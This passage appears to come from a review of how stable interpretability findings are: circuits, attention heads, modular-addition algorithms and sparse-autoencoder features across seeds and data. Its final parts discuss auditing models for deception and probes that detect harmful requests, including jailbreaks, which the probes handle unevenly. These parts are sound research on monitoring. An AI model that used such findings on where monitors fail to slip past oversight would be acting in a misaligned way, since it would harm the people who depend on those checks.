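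Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times, drawing prompts at random with replacement, so some prompts repeated and others dropped out. They ran EAP-IG on every version and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also tried fresh datasets and paraphrased prompts. In the table below, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

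| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Fresh datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

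Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is robust to rewording, while the selection of individual edges is sensitive to sampling noise. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because they did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, so the rows average over different tasks.

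Changing the search settings had even larger effects. On the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one setting returned a circuit with 28 edges and another returned one with 10. Their errors were almost identical, at 0.19 and 0.20, but the reported overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only three edges. A researcher who ran only one of these searches could not have told from its error that a very different circuit did about equally well.

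Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated edge importance exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, which approximates edge importance, it often exceeded the mean. Better approximations could reduce the noise that EAP adds, but not the variation between prompts that remains even with exact calculation.

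These results don't show that every published circuit is unstable. All the searches belonged to the EAP family, and the overlap measure weights marginal and essential edges equally, so the essential edges could be stable even if the marginal ones change. Many of the circuits also failed to reproduce the model's behaviour well, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that do. On the indirect-object task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, for example, all seven settings produced an error of at least 0.69.

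### Circuit stability as a sign of generalisation

We can also learn about a model from how its circuits vary. If a model uses one method for all addition problems, its circuit should be much the same for short and long numbers. Sun (2025) bases a measure on this idea in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*.

Sun avoids the step of selecting edges. A "soft circuit" gives every edge e a number, the average change in a performance measure L when that edge is disabled:

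c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(full model)]

Next, Sun divides a task into subtasks, calculates a soft circuit for each, and compares two subtasks by how similarly they rank the edges. The comparison, K, is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. A model is ε-circuit stable if, for every way of dividing the task under consideration,

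average of K(c₁, c₂) over randomly drawn pairs of subtasks > ε

To study addition in Gemma 2 2B, Sun divided it into 64 subtasks, one for each ordered pair of operand lengths from one to eight digits. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five clusters. Problems that put the longer number first were in a different cluster from those that put it second, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Swapping the two lengths also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.4 there was only one cluster, which suggests that all the subtasks rely on some common components.

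A second experiment changed the format of the logical expressions given to phi-1.5, another small model. Adding brackets to an expression like "not not True" doesn't affect its value, but it changed the model's soft circuits significantly and reduced performance by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and" or "or", brackets can change the answer, so a competent model might well process them differently. The soft circuits differed here too, but performance was steadier.

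Sun concludes that stability is desirable only where the task calls for it. That is reasonable, but it limits what the measure can establish, because either similar or different circuits can count as a good sign, depending on what the researcher already knows about the task. For tasks without an obvious structure, Sun divided the data at random. In one such task, judging whether statements about sport were plausible, prompting Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step raised both accuracy and stability. As Sun acknowledges, random parts of one dataset are not different subtasks, so this experiment measured something close to the resampling variation that Méloux and colleagues studied.

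Two samples of the same subtask can yield different circuits, so in the other experiments too, a difference between subtasks is meaningful only if it is larger than that variation. Sun used a permutation test to check this for the logical expressions. The method also needs examples of each subtask to calculate its circuit, so it can help explain why a model does badly on eight-digit sums only if it is given examples of them.

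### Simplified models that fail on new data

Researchers also explain a model by simplifying its activations, for example by plotting only the few directions in which they vary most. They then reason about the simplified version as though it were the model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) built such simplifications into working models to compare the simplified models' predictions with the originals'.

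They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The trained models appeared to do this much as a human programmer might. The first layer worked out the nesting depth at each position, and the second used this to find the matching bracket.

Friedman's group simplified the second layer, where attention depends on how well a query vector at the current position matches key vectors at earlier positions. One simplification used singular value decomposition to keep only the directions in which the keys and queries varied most. Another replaced each key and query with the nearest of a few cluster centres. Both used activations from 1,000 training sequences.

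With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from the training data. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

A simplified model can also generalise better than the original. The original models put almost all their attention on a single bracket, so Friedman's group tried putting all of it there. This version needed no fitting to data and matched the originals on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A researcher relying on it would have expected too much of the original models.

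The pattern was similar in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. These models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions agreed with them less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The largest gaps appeared when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. That head behaved like an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed.

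Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified models preserved coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer ones. Coarse features are enough on easy sequences. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but it would not solve the problem if an important feature accounts for little of the variation in the activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this in a small network trained to compute one easy and one hard feature. With only the two main directions of its activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it performed at chance on the hard one until the researchers kept at least four directions.

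### Forecasting behaviour from attention patterns

Researchers could also judge an explanation directly by what it predicts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues for this using the example of how a translation model handles gender. One explanation is that the model uses a person's profession as a proxy for gender, and another is that it represents gender directly. Both findings are reproducible, and researchers can tell which one should guide an attempt to change the model only by testing what each predicts for out-of-distribution text.

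In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to 270 small transformers, which they trained to label sequences of round brackets as true or false. In the training data, two rules always gave the same label. Under the first, a sequence is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also requires the brackets to be properly nested, so that none closes before it opens. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. The researchers tested the models on sequences like "())(()", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

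On these sequences, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and 18 only checked whether the sequence began with an opening bracket. Those 18 did not use this shortcut on the training data, where it fails, so their behaviour there gave no sign of it.

Li's group tried to predict which rule a model would follow from its attention on familiar sequences. They searched for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point from positions where they did not. Counting alone does not require this distinction. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unseen data. The method missed 32% of the models that followed the rule, because they had no such head.

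A simple baseline did better than these forecasts on models held out from the fitting. A predictor based on the heads ranked a nesting model above another model 85% of the time, where chance is 50%. A predictor based only on the training settings, such as the number of layers, did so 95% of the time. When a combination of settings was entirely new, the heads were the better predictor, at 73% compared with 54% for the training settings.

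Li's group repeated the exercise with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model has to move "does" to the front, not the earlier "doesn't". Of the models with an attention head that attended strongly to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences, 76% mostly chose the right word on unseen ones. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all the models did so, so the presence of such a head is only modestly informative.

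When Li and colleagues flattened attention in the bracket models, so that every position received equal weight, models with one type of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule less, while models with the other type followed it more. Heads of the second type were therefore a sign that a model had learned the rule, even though they interfered with it. Flattening attention reduced accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6% on average, and its effects there correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on unseen data. A causal test on familiar prompts can thus make a mechanism look unimportant when the model depends on it on other prompts.

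Li's forecasts succeeded where Friedman's simplified models failed partly because Li's group only had to predict which broad rule a model would follow, whereas a simplified model has to reproduce each individual prediction. The two groups also chose their evidence differently. Friedman's group used singular value decomposition, which keeps whatever varies most on familiar data, whether or not it matters on new data. Li's group looked for attention that tracks nesting, the property on which the two rules disagree. Models with such attention usually followed the nesting rule, though some models without it did too.

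Li's group could choose their evidence this way because they had a known set of candidate rules and many similar models whose behaviour on the unseen data they could check. An auditor of a single large model usually has neither. Without other models, the auditor cannot measure how often an attention pattern accompanies a rule. The candidate rules will also omit any shortcut that nobody has thought of, such as checking the first bracket.

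## Previous-token attention heads across random seeds and model sizes

Unlike Li's group, most circuit researchers study a single trained model. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, notes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small therefore typically don't know whether it also exists in the larger GPT-2 medium, or in a second GPT-2 small trained from a different random seed.

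Trott asks what would justify extending such a finding to models nobody has examined. Cognitive scientists face the same sampling problem when they test a few people to learn about human minds, and they have relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Interpretability researchers study whichever models companies and laboratories have released, and nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be.

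### What counts as the same circuit

Even with a good sample, a researcher needs to know what to look for in the second model. Suppose a circuit in the first model consists of head 1 in layer 3 and head 2 in layer 4. The heads in a layer all read the same input, and the layer adds their outputs together, so swapping two heads along with their weights wouldn't change the layer's output. There is therefore no reason to expect the heads with those numbers to do the same thing in the second model.

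Trott uses five criteria, called "axes of correspondence", for calling components "the same", and bases them on how neuroscientists match cell types between brains that differ in detail. Induction heads are a good example of such components. If "Mrs Potts" appeared earlier in a text and "Mrs" has just appeared again, an induction head raises the score for "Potts" as the next token. The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at "Potts" that the token before it was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies "Potts" from there.

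- **Functional** (the same job): heads that continue repeated sequences appear in models of many sizes.
- **Developmental** (a similar point in training): induction heads tend to form after 2 to 5 billion tokens.
- **Positional** (the same layer, or a similar relative depth): induction heads tend to sit a similar fraction of the way through the model.
- **Relational** (similar neighbours): an induction head works with a previous-token head by definition.
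- **Configurational** (a similar region of weight space, or a similar geometric shape): for induction heads, the claim would be that their weights always fall in one region.

Trott counts induction heads as matching on the first four axes but not the fifth. They may match on so many because spotting repetition directly helps a model predict the next token, and because researchers can define what the heads do in terms of tokens, without human concepts such as "indirect object".

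One objection is that function alone should decide whether two circuits are the same. Trott accepts that function is probably the only strictly necessary criterion, but still considers the other axes useful, because the case that two circuits are the same is stronger if they also develop at the same time, and a difference in timing may be traceable to some other difference between the models.

### The experiment on Pythia

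Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which are simple enough to expect in almost any language model. The test covered 36 Pythia models, with nine random seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), all trained on the same data. Trott examined each model at 16 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and 12 of these came from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. The input text was the Natural Stories Corpus, ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

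Let A(i, j) be the share of its attention that a head gives to token j when it processes token i. For a sentence of n tokens, the head's score is

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. In "Dogs chase red balls", with each word as one token, a head might give 0.9 of its attention from "chase" to "Dogs", 0.8 from "red" to "chase" and 0.7 from "balls" to "red". Then R = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, including the current one, would give the previous token 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of its attention, for a score of 0.36. On a 20-token sentence the same head would score only about 0.14, so a head is unlikely to score high on ordinary prose by accident.

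Trott averaged R over sentences and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model. At every model size, that score began to climb steeply at around 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. A single smooth curve based only on the number of training steps explained 95% of the variation in the score across all models and checkpoints. Larger models differed slightly from this curve, with scores that rose earlier and more steeply and reached a higher peak.

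The trajectories of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of different sizes 0.95. These high correlations are limited evidence of similarity, since any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. The timing is also fairly coarse, with only four checkpoints after step 1,000. Still, the rise came at about the same time in different seeds, when it could have come at very different times.

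The position of these heads was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but no reliable location. When Trott divided previous-token attention by the attention a token gives itself, only the results on position changed, not those on timing, so even the weak positional pattern depends on the choice of score.

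### Attention patterns and function

A high R shows where a head reads from, but not what it writes or whether later layers use that output, so Trott calls these "putative" previous-token heads.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, ran into this ambiguity when they compared phrases containing a word with several meanings, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter Pythia, one head in layer 3 gave an average of 76% of its attention from the ambiguous noun to the word that settled its meaning. Because that word always came immediately before the noun, a plain previous-token head would have produced the same pattern as a head that works out word senses.

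To separate the two explanations, Rivière and Trott put extra words between the clue and the noun (as in "tense kind of atmosphere") and wrote sentences in which the clue was a different part of speech. With these changes, the candidate heads in the small model attended to the clue less reliably, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model kept attending to it. Disabling the candidate heads made both models worse at distinguishing meanings, especially the small one. The small model's heads therefore helped it distinguish meanings, but their function was narrower than "disambiguation" suggests. When they repeated the developmental analysis on the small model's other seeds, the timing was similar, but the layer containing the key heads varied.

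### Objections to the search for general circuits

Trott agrees that generalisation is not a concern for researchers who only want to understand one particular model. A related objection is that automated tools will soon find circuits in any new model, so nobody will need to extrapolate. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how these circuits resemble each other. That reply isn't very persuasive for an auditor with one model to check. A better reason for caution about automated tools is that searches by Méloux and colleagues returned different circuits from resampled versions of the same prompts. An auditor who finds the expected circuit in a new model has some evidence that the search worked.

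The case study is also narrow, because it compares very simple heads in nearly identical models. Trott describes it as a lower bound on difficulty, since explanations ought to generalise here if generalisation is a realistic aim. Success here is therefore weak evidence about complex circuits or unrelated models. Trott also concedes that few developers release several seeds or intermediate checkpoints, which makes wider tests hard to run.

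### Whole circuits across training and scale

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied complete circuits rather than single components such as previous-token heads. They followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with subjects, completing a date range, and choosing a pronoun to match a name. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the model's performance.

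Components again appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens in most models, and the name-mover heads that copy the indirect object emerged between 2 and 8 billion.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, head 9 in layer 5 lost its role as the main successor head, a type that raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Head 0 in layer 11 took on more of that role at the same time. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

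To check whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues divided the indirect-object circuit into three steps. For each step, they disabled the heads assigned to it and measured the damage as a share of the damage from disabling every head that could have contributed. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they shifted little during training or between models of 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. So the same types of head remained responsible for most of the effect even when the individual heads changed.

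The 160-million-parameter model didn't use duplicate-token heads, while the larger ones did. Heads that lower the score of a repeated name worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they helped by lowering the wrong answer's score. Larger models also had larger circuits. The components found changed between checkpoints, sometimes late in training, but some of that may be noise, because the search used the method that Méloux and colleagues found to be unstable. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more solutions, and that all their models came from one family with the same training data.

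That work varied training time and size but not the seed. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) varied the seed in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, using 50 seeds for each configuration with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each with 12 layers. For every head in one model, they looked for the head in the same layer of another model whose attention pattern was most similar over 100 prompts. This method doesn't rely on head numbers, which are arbitrary. It is also a generous test, because only the best match counts.

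In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Letting a head match one from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so most of the unmatched heads had not simply moved to another layer. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, and the instability was worse in deeper models and on longer prompts. In the deeper layers, unstable heads also tended to matter more to the model than stable heads in the same layers. These results make previous-token heads look like a favourable case. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads that write to it. Training with a form of weight decay, which discourages large weights, made the heads more stable.

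### One algorithm or several for modular addition

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a more exact comparison, because researchers can try to work out the entire algorithm. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups in *A Toy Model of Universality*. One group consists of the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two reorderings, the network has to output the single reordering that is equivalent to doing one and then the other.

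They concluded that the networks use matrices. A network stores each element a as a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and then scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Several sets of matrices satisfy the requirement for any group, and a network can use one or more of them.

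Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in networks of two architectures trained on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. But 50 networks trained on the reordering task from different seeds varied in which sets of matrices they learned, how many, and in what order. The researchers call these results evidence for "weak universality" (shared principles) and against "strong universality" (the same features and circuits every time).

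Modular addition is a special case of the same task. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Earlier work had found a network that placed each number on a circle and added the angles, so 10 (300°) plus 3 (90°) gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) named this the Clock algorithm and described a second one, the Pizza, which averages the two positions as points in the plane. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at an angle of 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°.

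For numbers a and b and a candidate answer c, with w setting how the numbers are spaced around the circle, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the Pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks get round this by using several circles with different spacings.

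Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed at equal weights. They rated each network from 0 to 1, with a higher rating meaning that the score of the right answer depended less on a − b. The standard network was rated 0.85, as expected for a Clock, and the fixed one 0.17, as expected for a Pizza. Increasing the strength of attention between these extremes produced a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used other solutions, which the study left largely unexplained.

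In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza both implement the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks' looser version, each neuron responds when the answer falls in a certain arc of one circle, and only the right answer lies in the active arcs of all the circles.

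An abstraction this broad could fit almost any network that works, a problem it shares with the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied. But it makes the testable prediction that the number of circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus (the 12 in clock arithmetic). The counts in Clock, Pizza and simpler networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. McCracken and colleagues also dispute the matrix algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues, citing later work that found a mechanism based on subsets of the group in networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions. Some of the disagreement about universality is therefore about how to interpret the same kind of network, not about differences between networks.

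In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), members of the same team jointly analysed all the first-layer neurons tuned to one circle, including neurons in the networks that Zhong's group had released. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the neurons' activations formed the filled disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, the team concluded that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a doughnut-shaped surface, which flattens into the disc.

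That is good evidence against two unrelated mechanisms in the first layer. The networks still aren't identical, because their outputs differ (0.85 versus 0.17).

### Which descriptions recur

Across these studies, a component's job and approximate time of appearance recur far more reliably than its layer, and its head number doesn't recur at all. Researchers find the same algorithm across networks when they describe it by component types or abstract steps, but not when they specify the exact heads, circles or matrices. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows for this variation in its test cases by training networks with two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer to carry out the same known program.

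Someone moving to a new seed can use the coarse description to decide what to search for, but has to search again to find which head to disable or edit.

Coarse descriptions also recur partly because they rule out less. The abstract algorithm for modular addition covers both networks that Zhong and colleagues compared, but it doesn't predict how the networks differed when reduced to one circle each. The fixed-attention network failed completely at certain differences between a and b, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on that difference. Predicting this requires the finer description, which varies between networks.

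## Sparse autoencoders, retrained and applied to new data

Researchers can retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE) while leaving the target model unchanged. If the SAE's features are the units in which the model computes, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. This is a stricter test than comparing two language models trained from different seeds, because some of those models' components would be expected to differ.

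### From an activation to labelled features

An SAE's encoder computes the list z of feature activities from an activation x, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, which together form the SAE's dictionary. The function σ sets weak activities to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise, on average over millions or billions of activations,

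loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by α, penalises activity. In the original design, S(z) is the sum of the activities, which is known as an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty because its σ keeps only the k largest activities.

Take an activation with two numbers, x = (2.9, 4.1), and three features with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions and both offsets are zero.

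1. The encoder multiplies x by each direction and gets 2.9, 4.1 and 5.02.
2. With k = 1, only the largest activity survives, so z = (0, 0, 5.02).
3. The decoder returns 5.02 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.01, 4.02).
4. The squared error is about 0.02.

The first two features together would rebuild x exactly, with activities of 2.9 and 4.1. Under an L1 penalty with α = 0.1, their loss is 0.1 × 7.0 = 0.70, while the loss for the third feature alone is 0.02 + 0.1 × 5.02 = 0.52. If the training text produces many activations like this one, training favours a dictionary that includes d₃, so the features an SAE learns depend on that text.

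The label that a language model writes for a feature can be wrong even when the feature is useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly but had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". Average label scores can also mislead. In research notes from Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe an imaginary SAE in which most features respond to particular word pairs and the few others do all the reconstruction. The average score would be high because word pairs are easy to describe, even though the few others might be unintelligible. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

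### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and varied only the initial weights.

The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up across SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. That threshold is fairly lenient because it allows directions up to 46 degrees apart, although two random directions in a space this large would be almost at right angles.

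Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of a Pythia model, with the same data but different random seeds, and found that the two shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

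Many unmatched features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, while larger dictionaries and a higher number of active features reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable, which helps explain why earlier work on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common.

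This instability can be hard to see in published collections of SAEs. Google DeepMind started every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier report of features matching across layers depended on the shared seed.

The amount of training data also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Even at the smaller sizes, reconstruction and the accuracy of single-feature classifiers were close to the reference, but the dictionaries needed much more data to converge. The table shows the overlap with the reference for two SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit across a whole batch of activations.

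| Training activations | L1 penalty: shared | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 83% | 29% |

A feature has the "same partner" when the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and it is "shared" when it also meets the 0.7 threshold. Partners can still have little in common. In one pair with only moderate similarity, the smaller SAE's feature responded to medical words, particularly about cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

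These percentages may overstate the overlap between SAEs trained from different random seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same initial weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries must converge as the data grow, provided that four conditions hold:

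- Both runs have the same objective.
- The average loss in each run approaches the same limit.
- Training finds the lowest loss.
- Every solution with the lowest loss has the same features, apart from their order.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between SAEs to training that settles into different local minima, which would break the third condition. If the fourth condition fails, the same activations have several equally good decompositions, so two SAEs can differ and both be correct.

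Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* with 96 TopK SAEs trained from different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. For each of the 16,384 features in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

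Unstable features from different seeds occupied the same part of activation space, as expected if they are alternative descriptions of the same structure. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for another's about as well as for its own. The pattern also appeared in artificial data with known features, where 20 features that all lay in one plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, while 80 features without that restriction almost always reappeared.

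However, the shared region is large. Its effective dimension is about 60% of GPT-2's 768, so two sets of features could both lie in it and have little else in common. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some features may be unstable for other reasons.

Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Labels for unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more often, with "substring" appearing in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though labels could still score well. Retraining with a second seed can therefore reveal a problem that label scores don't show.

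About 8% of features remained unstable after training on 10 billion activations. An L1 penalty reduced the share to 0.3%, but it also lowered the variance the SAE explained from 89% to 83%. Building a new SAE from a pool of the features that recurred across seeds was more promising, since it improved stability with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

So different seeds can give equally valid dictionaries, at least for some of the features that differ between them. A single dictionary is enough for an auditor who finds a feature and can test its effects directly, but it helps much less when the auditor finds no feature for deception, because another seed might produce one. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and use the list to check that the model will never lie. That would require a complete dictionary, which no single SAE provides.

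### Detecting concepts in new text

SAE features could be useful even if they are not unique. A classifier that relies on a few meaningful features might generalise better than a probe with thousands of weights, because it might be less likely to pick up patterns that occur only in its training data.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They fitted a classifier to the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including ordinary linear probes. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

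Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE classifiers to a practitioner's available methods improved test results. They simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on separate validation data, because reporting the best of many SAEs on the test data would have favoured SAEs unfairly. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAEs did not help on average when data were scarce or one class was rare, and SAE classifiers had no advantage over linear probes when some training labels were wrong.

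SAE classifiers often lost more accuracy than linear probes on eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language or named cartoon characters instead of historical figures. On one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it was inactive on the French phrase. Its label referred to mentions of living rooms without specifying English.

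Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant features had caused the failures. They asked a language model to rank the features by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two of the tasks, far less than it had fallen when the data changed. The main problem was that relevant features, like the one for living rooms, didn't generalise.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers that used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, such classifiers beat a probe that read only the last token on 19.6% of tasks, but they won on only 8.7% when the comparison also included a probe that learned which tokens to read. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), which includes tests on data that differ from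 the training data, also finds that pooling SAE features in this way beats probing raw activations. But in the same study, adding a prompt about the task considerably improved raw-activation probes, especially on shifted data. The outcome depends heavily on how much effort goes into the baseline. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, members of Kantamneni's team recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative.

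Features also differ widely in how well they generalise, which averages hide. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues looked for SAE features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Ordinary probes did better than these features within one domain, but in new domains the features' performance ranged from almost random to better than the probes.

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to safety monitoring, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. The out-of-distribution test used requests from other sources and two new jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests with alarming text, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful prompt in capital letters.

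A linear probe scored an AUC of 0.999 on this test. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Those that used several were nearly perfect on the kinds of request they were trained on but distinctly worse on new kinds. The team had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

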